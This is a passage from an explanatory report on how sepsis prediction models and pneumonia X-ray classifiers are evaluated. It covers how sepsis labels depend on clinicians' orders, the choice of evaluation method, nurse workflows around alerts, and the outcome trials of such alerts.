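| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
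| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

ESM v2 beat ESM v1 at every site and every threshold. To account for clinician recognition, the researchers moved the cut-off time back to the patient's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if there was one before the criteria were met. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Kamran and colleagues had found that ESM v1 was no better than chance at that stage, so this is good evidence that a model can rank patients usefully before their doctors act.

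But part of the high AUROC comes from easy comparisons. Half of the encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, which suggests that many were emergency visits by people who soon went home. Ranking a septic patient above someone with a sprained wrist raises a model's AUROC, but doctors can already tell those patients apart. Dutta and colleagues, for example, reported an AUROC of 0.89 across all patients, 68% of whom went home from the emergency department, but 0.75 among those admitted from it. ESM v1's AUROC at the four health systems also included these easy comparisons, so the second version's advantage over it there is still meaningful.

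Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis already present when patients arrive than the more complex sepsis that develops in hospital. This would help explain why Michigan, where most cases began after the patient had left the emergency department, had the lowest AUROC.

### How a record comes to show sepsis

ESM v2 learns from labels that follow Sepsis-3, the international definition set out in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016). The definition refers to a dysregulated response to infection, which no hospital database records. *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, a companion paper by Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), evaluated criteria that researchers could apply to patients' records instead. In a study like Wong and colleagues', a program applies these criteria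 roughly as follows.

1. It looks for a *suspected infection*, which requires both a culture and antibiotics. In the usual version, antibiotics must follow a culture within 72 hours, or a culture must follow antibiotics within 24 hours.
2. It looks for *organ dysfunction* between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. The measure is the SOFA score, which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems, and the patient's total must rise by at least 2 points.
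3. If it finds both, it labels the patient as septic and assigns a time of onset.

Researchers use the name Sepsis-3 for definitions that differ in detail. Wong and colleagues describe the time windows the other way round, with the first antibiotic dose anywhere from 72 hours before the culture to 24 hours after it. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* uses the full SOFA score only in intensive care and a shorter bedside version elsewhere, and sets the onset of sepsis at the time of suspected infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* uses the bedside version throughout.

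Every variant depends on a clinician to order a culture and antibiotics, and the culture counts even if nothing grows. *Association of Postoperative Stress Hyperglycemia Ratio with Suspected Infection, Culture Positivity, Sepsis*, a 2026 study of neurosurgery patients, is unusually explicit about this and calls suspected infection an "indicator of clinical suspicion", not a confirmed diagnosis. The organ score also depends on staff, because failing kidneys or a failing liver add points only if someone has sent blood to the laboratory.

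So a model that "predicts sepsis" in these studies is predicting that a patient's organs will get worse and that her doctors will treat her for a possible infection. Usually this coincides with sepsis. When it doesn't, the model's score depends on what the doctors did, not on whether the patient had sepsis. Suppose a patient has sepsis, but her doctors attribute her confusion to her age, and she dies without a culture or antibiotics. If the model gave her a high score, the analysis would count it as a false alarm. Another patient has heart failure and no infection, but her doctors order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution while her kidneys worsen. If the model flagged her, the analysis would count it as a success.

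Removing antibiotics from the inputs does not fix this, because they are still part of the label. A model that learns which patients doctors tend to treat will score well even if it never sees an antibiotic order. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis left out untreated sepsis.

Nobody knows how many such patients there are. Most people who become seriously ill in a hospital probably get antibiotics eventually, and a patient whose doctors take two days to suspect an infection still counts as a case, so a model's warning on the first day would count as correct. The label therefore works reasonably well for testing whether a model can detect sepsis before doctors who are slow to recognize it, but it can't be used to test whether a model finds the patients whom doctors miss altogether, which was one of the original hopes for such software.

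The label improves on the billing codes behind ESM v1 because Sepsis-3 requires measured organ damage. A panel of doctors could instead review each chart, which Wong and colleagues call the reference standard, but the physicians surveyed by Rhee and colleagues agreed little better than chance on difficult cases. Every version of the sepsis label depends in part on a clinician's judgement.

An alert can also cause a patient to meet the definition of sepsis by prompting a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility but found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch, and all four systems had already been using alerts from ESM v1. Dutta and colleagues ran ESM v2 without showing doctors the scores, and its AUROC of 0.89 was within the range at the four systems. Alerts therefore seem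 unlikely to account for much of the model's accuracy.

### Three definitions, one model

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition". American hospitals deal with at least three. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3. The federal agency that runs Medicare judges hospitals by SEP-1, which relies on older criteria that combine signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis across the population, requires a blood culture, several days of antibiotics and organ dysfunction, so patients who get only a precautionary dose or two don't count.

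Dutta and colleagues scored the same 198,494 encounters, from March to August 2024, against all three definitions. They had trained their copy of the model on Sepsis-3 alone.

| | Adult Sepsis Event | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded onset of sepsis | Earliest of culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | Culture or antibiotics, whichever came first | Two signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction |
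| Median time from arrival to onset | 1.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 5.9% | 11.4% | 6.8% |
| Median lead time at that threshold | 1.4 hours | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours |

Oddly, the model ranked patients best under a definition it had never been trained on. A likely explanation, which Dutta and colleagues did not test, is that a definition with a later onset gives the model more time to collect data before the researchers stop counting its scores. The AUROC rises in the same order as the time to onset. SEP-1 also defines sepsis largely through temperature, pulse and laboratory values, which are among the model's inputs, so the model may already have received most of the qualifying data by the time a patient meets the definition.

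The PPV, by contrast, was highest for Sepsis-3, mainly because more patients met that definition. A hospital that judged the model on SEP-1 would count many of the same alerts as false. The PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold under any of the definitions.

SEP-1 looks like the definition that depends least on doctors' decisions, but how much it depends on them varies with how researchers compute it. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, a study of SEP-1's effects on patients, counted a case only if a blood culture had been ordered, whatever the result.

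### The first lactate order

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test on ESM v2, keeping only the scores from before a doctor's first order of a given kind. For Sepsis-3, stopping at the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotic did not lower the AUROC, but stopping at the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

The result for cultures and antibiotics is less reassuring than it looks. Under Sepsis-3, these researchers had already set the onset at the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first, and discarded every later score, so stopping at the same orders again could remove very little. SEP-1 provides a better test because its onset doesn't depend on those orders, and there the AUROC did fall slightly. The same overlap may have made the fall smaller in the four-system study. At Michigan, the median lead time of correct alerts was 7.3 hours before the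 patient met the criteria and 7.1 hours before the first order, so the two cut-offs were probably close together for many patients. In both studies, the AUROC before doctors act is more informative than the size of the fall.

A lactate test is not part of the Sepsis-3 label, so doctors can order one well before the recorded onset. But Wong and colleagues also measured the AUROC before the first lactate order and got 0.81 at Michigan, 0.83 at Oregon and 0.90 at the other two systems. These values are at most 0.02 lower than those without the restriction. It is unclear why the same model would lose 0.14 at Mass General Brigham.

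The published figures don't settle this, so what follows is inference. When Dutta and colleagues stopped at the lactate order, the AUROC fell but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The AUPRC is roughly the average PPV across all thresholds, and random predictions give an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the condition. If the model had only lost useful information about the same patients, both measures should have fallen. The rise in AUPRC suggests that the group changed and contained a larger share of septic patients.

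This would happen if the analysis kept only patients who had a lactate order. Doctors order lactate when they are worried, so the patients with sprained wrists would drop out, and the model would have to rank sick people against one another. Results for another group in the same study fit this explanation closely. Triage nurses had put 1,245 emergency patients in the most urgent category, and 18.2% of them had sepsis. The AUROC for this group was 0.74 and the AUPRC 0.34, almost the same as the results for scores before the lactate order, even though the researchers counted all of this group's scores up to onset. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, moved the cut-off for patients who had an order and left everyone else in the analysis, so their mix of patients hardly changed.

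Label leakage is another possible explanation. Mass General Brigham trained the model on its own records, and the model may have learned to treat a lactate result as a sign that a doctor was worried. Leakage alone would not raise the AUPRC, but it could be present along with a change in the patients that hides it. Local habits could also contribute. If a hospital's nurses send a lactate for every feverish patient on arrival, a cutoff at that order leaves the model with almost no data. A direct test would compare the model's AUROC with and without the scores after the lactate order, using only patients who had one.

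The change in patients seems the best of the three explanations because it accounts for both measures. Even if this explanation is right, an AUROC of about 0.75 may still be a fair estimate of the model's ability among patients doctors are unsure about.

### One score per patient or one per alert

A model that produces a score every 15 minutes gives a patient 288 scores in three days. Most of the AUROCs so far come from *patient-level* scoring, which counts only whether the model flagged the patient before sepsis began. In *prediction-level* scoring, researchers judge each score separately by whether sepsis followed within a set time, such as the next eight hours.

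A hypothetical patient's score crosses the threshold three hours after she arrives, falls back, and stays low until she develops sepsis in her thirtieth hour. If the researchers use her highest score before onset, the model is counted as having detected her sepsis. At the prediction level, where each score is judged by whether sepsis follows within eight hours, the early alert is a false alarm and the low scores just before onset are misses.

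In June 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. The hospitals ran Epic's general version of ESM v2 silently, without local training. The researchers set the threshold at 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation.

| | Patient level | Prediction level |
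|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The researchers argue that the patient-level method makes the model look more accurate than it is. For septic patients, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignored any false alarms on earlier days. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The direction of this bias depends on the hospital's patients. In Kamran's study at Michigan, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and the same kind of scoring probably made the model look less accurate than it was.

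The prediction-level figure of 0.62 is also lower than those from other hospitals. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an eight-hour window. Local training may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the Tufts researchers calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and scores were far more likely to cross the threshold in the first two hours than later. Pooling all hours therefore raises the AUROC when the model scores new arrivals above patients on their third day, a ranking that could be made from time since admission alone.

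A hospital should choose between the two methods based on what its staff do with an alert. The patient-level PPV is close to what staff will experience if a first alert puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of her stay, but the prediction-level PPV is the relevant figure if a nurse has to go to the bedside for every alert. For sepsis within the next 12 hours, Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

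### What each hospital still has to supply

Even with local training, the same score can mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases at Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's. The best threshold can also vary within one health system. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Somebody at each hospital therefore has to run the model on local patients and choose a threshold. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* describes a tool for this purpose and says that predictive models need local analysis and tuning. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently first and to budget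 for monitoring it afterwards.

The right threshold doesn't make the alerts equally reliable at every site. Sepsis was more common among the patients analysed at Michigan (4.1%) than at Emory (3.5%), which would raise Michigan's PPV if all else were equal. But Michigan's PPV was about half of Emory's, because the model raised false alarms for 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis and only 6% of Emory's.

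The model also depends on a nurse or technician drawing blood quickly. Epic found that scores in the first hour were erratic for patients without a complete blood count (a routine test of red cells, white cells and platelets) and told researchers to disregard those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count by then. These patients made up 9.8% of the sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% at Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. How fast a hospital gets a blood count depends on its workflow, its laboratory and how crowded it is.

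The 60% sensitivity applies only to the septic patients who remained after the exclusions. At Michigan, 69.9% remained, so the model could flag about 42% of all septic patients. At Emory, it could flag 54%. This loss may matter less than it appears to, since a patient who meets the criteria within an hour has probably arrived visibly ill, and her doctors may already be treating her. But a hospital can't rely on the model to detect sepsis in many of its sickest new arrivals.

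Alerts cluster in the first hours after admission, when staff are busiest with a new patient. Hospitals often respond by silencing repeat alerts for a time. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but left most of the remaining ones false. At Tufts, the same rule lowered the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. The researchers attribute this drop to early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis. The silence that follows can cover the hours when a second alert would have been correct. A hospital committee that sets the silent period to spare its nurses therefore also decides which septic patients the model can warn about. Wong and colleagues suggest that a bedside check by a nurse, or a short team meeting, could separate true alerts from false ones.

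## Sepsis alerts designed around nurses and doctors

The bedside check that Wong and colleagues suggest has a precedent at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, where, in November 2018, nurses began sorting sepsis alerts before any doctor heard about them. An earlier program at the hospital had shown busy frontline staff a pop-up in the patient's electronic record, which fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications and that patients did no better.

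This is called alert fatigue. People who get many false alarms stop paying attention to any alarms. It also affects newer software. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold and accepting more missed cases. Duke instead changed who gets the alert and what that person does next.

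### Duke's Sepsis Watch in use

Duke's replacement, Sepsis Watch, consists of a model, a tablet application and a nursing routine. One doctor urged the planners to "think beyond detection", because clinicians felt that most failures in sepsis care happened after somebody had spotted the problem. The hospital's records fit this view. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, looked at 1,377 adults who developed sepsis in the emergency department in the months before the launch. Staff met the three-hour deadline for blood cultures in 90% of cases and for lactate in 77%, but for antibiotics in only 62%. Just 51% of patients got all three on time. Since a culture order usually signals suspicion, much of the shortfall lay between suspicion and treatment. (If a culture order helped to decide who counted as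 septic, as it does under Sepsis-3, the 90% is somewhat inflated.)

The model is a recurrent neural network, a kind of deep learning suited to measurements that arrive over time. Every hour it estimates each patient's chance of meeting the sepsis criteria within the next four hours. A separate program that uses no machine learning checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets the criteria. The tablet shows each patient as a coloured card: black for those who meet the criteria, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low.

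A rapid response nurse carries the Sepsis Watch tablet. These nurses have critical-care experience and go to deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital, so they fit Sepsis Watch around other urgent work. When a card turns black or red, the nurse phones the attending doctor in the emergency department, who does not see the tablet. The doctor decides whether the patient needs sepsis treatment. If so, the nurse moves the card to a treatment list and tracks the tests and drugs due within three and six hours. If a doctor has ordered an antibiotic and nobody has given it, the nurse phones the emergency department again. At first these calls went to a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass them on, but Duke soon had them go straight to the bedside nurse.

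Four out of five red cards were false alarms (a PPV of 20%), but the workload stayed manageable because there were few red cards. During a three-month silent run before the launch, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and about 7 were at high risk.

Roughly two-thirds of these patients had already met a fixed rule. Some may have had a red card earlier, in which case the deep learning model gave useful notice. For the rest, Sepsis Watch found in the record that they had met the rule and made a particular person responsible for acting on it, but it didn't predict anything.

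### Work that nobody had planned

The workflow called for a nurse to see the patient's card and call the doctor. Before calling, nurses also opened the patient's full record and read the complaint, history, laboratory values and emergency staff's notes so that they could answer the doctor's questions, a step Sendak's team had not designed. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes other habits, based on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. Nurses grouped several patients from one area into a single call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Some mentioned a detail from the chart early on to show that this wasn't a cold call.

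The nurses needed tact because they were calling doctors they had hardly worked with before, about patients they had never seen. Some doctors feared at first that the calls would expose them to malpractice suits. Others asked why the program had flagged a patient, and the nurses couldn't answer because the model's output doesn't include reasons. Staff came up with their own explanations. WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (2020) describes a nurse who believed that the software searched records for keywords, and a doctor who told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians.

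In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins call what the nurses did repair work. A new system disrupts working relationships, such as the custom that doctors direct nurses and not the reverse, and someone has to repair them before the technology works as intended. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this work, which Elish and Watkins argue is often hidden and undervalued.

Sendak and colleagues estimated that the planned work took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or about four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the many students and trainees. In the last four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the emergency department.

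The doctors were less impressed by the alerts than the nurses were. One said that with every order for blood cultures, "sixty minutes later I'll get a phone call from Sepsis Watch". ESM v1 drew the same complaint. Duke's developers had knowingly included antibiotics and lactate tests among the inputs, because information about clinicians' actions improved the predictions. Another doctor recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch.

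The interviews covered only fifteen volunteers, four of whom had helped design the program, so they can't show how common such cases were. But Duke acted on them and stopped requiring a call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. A nurse who sees this in the chart can drop the alert, which removes some of the redundant warnings that label leakage produces without removing any of the model's inputs.

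The human step takes time. Nurses sometimes waited for more results before they felt confident enough to call about a red card, and a doctor in the middle of a resuscitation could be unreachable for an hour or two. If the model predicts sepsis only four hours ahead, these delays can use up much of the warning time.

### The score without the nurses

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) have since tested Sepsis Watch's model at another health system, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. They used 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.943 at Duke's own emergency department. The model therefore ranked patients by risk about as well in a different kind of hospital, with little variation between sites.

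Easy comparisons among emergency patients probably raised the AUROC, as with ESM v2. The AUPRC (roughly the average PPV) was between 0.177 and 0.252. Most alerts would still be false, as they were at Duke, and someone at Summa would have to sort the true ones from the false.

The validation tests only the score, so its figures would be the same whether a nurse phoned about every red card or nobody looked at the tablet. A hospital that installs the software gets the ranking, but it still has to find and train the nurses and persuade the emergency doctors to answer their calls. Sepsis prediction looks fairly separable here as a ranking task, but much less so as a way of getting patients treated.

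### Did patients do better?

Duke's own evaluation has 32,003 participants and defines the intervention as the model, the dashboard and the response team together, according to the registration listed in BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*. It compares patients from before and after the launch. Duke's researchers had considered randomising patients but worried that a small group of intensively trained nurses would also apply their new habits to patients in the comparison group.

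The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the system, says that completion of the three-hour sepsis bundle, the set of tests and treatments due in that time, doubled. That claim must rest on a stricter definition or a baseline other than the 51% measured in 2018, since doubling 51% gives more than 100%. Even if the claim is right, the alerts themselves may not explain the improvement. According to Royer's 2020 summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis on doctors' minds.

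The best-known outcome figures come from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, developed at Johns Hopkins. Unlike Duke's model, it lists the reason for each flag (Freethink, *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*). It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals in the Baltimore and Washington region from April 2018 to September 2020. The main analysis, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before anyone had started antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed about 4,200 of these alerts within three hours and nearly 2,700 later, according to TechNewsLit. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026).

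Because both groups had alerts, this comparison measures how patients fared when clinicians answered quickly, not how they would have fared at the same hospitals without TREWS. Whatever made the clinicians quick may also have helped the patients in other ways. The invented figures below illustrate an extreme case, in which confirming an alert has no effect on survival, but clinicians on well-staffed shifts answer more alerts promptly and lose fewer patients.

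| | Well-staffed shifts | Short-staffed shifts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients with an alert | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Mortality, however fast the response | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| Alerts confirmed within three hours | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Deaths among these patients | 112 | 88 | 200 (16.7%) |
| Alerts confirmed later | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Deaths among these patients | 28 | 132 | 160 (20.0%) |

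The gap is 3.3 points, the same as the published one, even though the alerts did nothing. The TREWS researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, which accounts for some of these differences but may not remove all of them. Confounding can also make a prompt response seem less useful than it is, if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look worst. A real benefit is plausible because delays in treatment are consistently associated with higher mortality, but its size is uncertain.

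### Before and after the switch

COMPOSER, at the University of California San Diego, is a deep-learning model that follows more than 150 variables per patient, according to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024). It alerts nurses, who decide whether to tell a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) compared 6,217 septic patients from before and after two emergency departments began using COMPOSER. Bundle completion rose by 5.0 percentage points and in-hospital mortality from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported telling a doctor in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. This last comparison has the same weakness as the one for TREWS.

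The increase in completed bundles seems too small to explain the whole fall in deaths. For every 100 septic patients, five more got the full bundle and about two fewer died. If the extra bundles explained all of the improvement, they would have saved nearly two in every five of the people who got them, yet at Duke fewer than one in ten septic emergency patients died. So either the alerts also helped in ways the bundle measure doesn't capture, perhaps by bringing antibiotics forward for patients who would have met the deadline anyway, or something other than COMPOSER also lowered mortality. Chance may also have played a part.

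Hospitals in north-west London used a digital alert that drew on live data from patient records. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary by the research group that evaluated the alert, reports a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among flagged patients, who were also 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. If 10 in 100 flagged patients would otherwise have died, that reduction would mean between one and two fewer deaths per 100, close to the San Diego result.

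A hospital that installs a sepsis alert tends to make other changes to sepsis care at the same time. It may retrain its nurses or rewrite its treatment protocol in the same year. Mortality may already have been falling, or the mix of patients may have changed. Researchers who compare outcomes before and after the alert will attribute all of these effects to it unless they can subtract them. They can try to do this by looking at hospitals that changed something else. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) compares three English hospital trusts that introduced sepsis screening tools, one on paper and two digital, with a fourth that introduced electronic records but no sepsis tool. The fourth trust shows what can happen to outcomes when only the record system changes.

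Alerts can prompt the orders that make a patient count as septic, so mild cases that used to go unrecorded can enter the figures. The death rate *per case* will then fall even if the alerts save no lives.

This may have happened at a children's health system. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined two emergency departments where an alert to the nurse prompted staff to call a sepsis huddle, a quick meeting about the patient. Mortality among septic children fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a change that was not statistically significant. But the share of visits recorded as sepsis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%. Across all visits, deaths among septic children went from 1.7 to 1.6 per 10,000.

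Patients received their first dose of fluid about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the difference for antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance. Rates of admission to intensive care hardly changed. The model was also less accurate than its vendor had reported, so we can't tell whether the improvement was modest because of the predictions or the huddles.

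### The randomised evidence

A trial can avoid these problems by assigning the alerts at random. The largest such trial, SCREEN, took place on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes its stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alerts, but at a randomly assigned time. According to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, all the wards spent the first two months without visible alerts, and then another five wards switched over every two months until all 45 had them.

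The software also ran on wards that had not switched yet, but hid its results from staff. Researchers could therefore identify patients there who would have triggered an alert and see what happened to them without one. How quickly a doctor responded did not affect which group a patient was in, which is the main advantage over the TREWS analysis.

The alert itself used qSOFA, a simple score that counts three bedside signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Duke's team had considered qSOFA for its own hospital but rejected it, partly because it does not accurately identify patients who will develop sepsis.

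Arabi and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in March 2025. Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). After an alert, staff who could see it were 30% more likely to test lactate within 12 hours and about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. There were also signs of harm, including more patients starting kidney dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often multiplies after antibiotics.

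In a stepped-wedge trial such as SCREEN, the patients with alerts mostly come from later months than the patients without them, so the result depends on how well the analysis adjusts for changes over time. Covid-19 made that adjustment harder because some of the wards had to take Covid patients partway through. SCREEN is still better evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives than any of the non-randomised comparisons, and its alert was a rule that a nurse could apply from memory.

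Trials of learned models are scarcer. A 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, covered 11 studies, only three of which measured effects on patients or their care. One, in a Thai emergency department, randomised groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of septic patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. The review reports significant benefits to patients in two of the three studies. The other two, a study of TREWS and a before-and-after study of a deep-learning alert, both reported such benefits, so the randomised trial is the one that showed faster treatment but no clear gain in outcomes.

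Some sepsis alerts have changed very little when tested. Sendak and colleagues (2019) list Duke's old pop-up and an electronic alert for severe sepsis, tested in a randomised evaluation, among the failed attempts to improve detection with technology. ESM v1 belongs in the same group at some hospitals. Its median lead time in the Texas emergency departments was zero minutes, so even if staff had responded to every alert, it often could not have sped up care.

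### Prediction or an organised response

SCREEN compared a simple alert with no alert, and its results suggest that a hospital can reduce deaths without sophisticated prediction. It didn't test whether better prediction would help further. A more accurate model might catch the same patients with fewer false alarms, or catch them before their blood pressure falls.

One trial came close to testing the other half, the follow-through. In 2018, Massachusetts General Hospital met the national sepsis measure in 47% of cases, compared with 55% nationally, according to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry. Leisman, Deng and colleagues, in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024), used software to find patients with suspected sepsis whose care was still incomplete within an hour of a deadline. In alternate weeks, the software paged the responsible clinician with a reminder.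 It did not forecast anything about the patient's health.

In the trial, 1,377 of 3,269 patients were about to miss a deadline. Doctors placed all the required orders on time for about 30% of these patients in the reminder weeks, compared with 21% in the other weeks. Mortality was about the same, although the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. The reminders clearly changed what doctors did, but most of these patients still didn't get all their orders on time. A doctor paged about an overdue antibiotic still has to read the page during a busy shift, whereas Duke's nurses could phone again.

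Before computers screened for sepsis, nurses did it on paper, and studies of that screening also have trouble separating the effect of detection from the effect of the response. In *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a 2026 review, 11 of 17 studies introduced screening together with another change, most often a new treatment protocol, and only six introduced screening alone. Hospitals have good practical reasons to combine them, since a warning doesn't help without a plan for responding to it, but when the combination works, people tend to credit the model.

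The commentary that reported the 13% response rate attributes much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, and contrasts this with ESM v1. Their involvement probably helped, and Duke's experience also suggests this. But the commentary acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their training data, their definitions of sepsis and the hospitals that used them. The TREWS mortality figure also came from an observational comparison.

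A clearer answer would need a trial that held the response constant. The same rapid response nurses could carry the same tablet on every ward, while a learned model determined the red cards on some wards and qSOFA determined them on others. Any difference in deaths would come from the prediction. A second comparison could keep the model and replace the nurses with pop-ups. None of the trials above made either comparison.

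Hospitals are also automating part of the nurses' job. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert for general deterioration, not only sepsis. When a patient's score is high enough, the software calls the rapid response team without waiting for ward staff to make the decision. Hospitals that did this saw more team activations and fewer inpatient deaths, though the finding is again an association. The software removed the dependence on staff to decide when to call for help, but patients still depended on a team being free to come.

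## X-ray classifiers that learned hospital routines

A sepsis model takes doctors' orders as inputs, so their suspicions clearly influence its score. Human influence is less obvious in an X-ray classifier, whose task seems easier to isolate because it receives only a picture of the patient's body. Staff still decide who gets an X-ray, how urgently and on which machine, and these decisions leave traces in the picture.

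Radiographers often place a small metal marker beside the patient to show left or right, and the markers differ between hospitals, so they can show where an X-ray was taken. Staff use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave the ward. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the emergency department and the inpatient wards had portable machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to tell the two departments' images apart, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common in the ward images (41.1%) than in the emergency images (32.8%), so a network can use the department to help predict the diagnosis.

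### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and most of its images came from portable machines. Its labels were also broader, because the labelling software counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

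The researchers trained networks on images from Mount Sinai, the NIH or both, and tested them on new images from all three systems.

| Training images | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC at the NIH | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined test images, but within either hospital it was no better than a network trained only on that hospital's images. The combined test contains many pairs of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a network can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, scored 0.861.

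The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore mostly reflects an inflated first figure. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC of the three networks in Indiana, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to be sure of the ranking. Adding a second hospital's images may have improved the network while making its internal test misleading.

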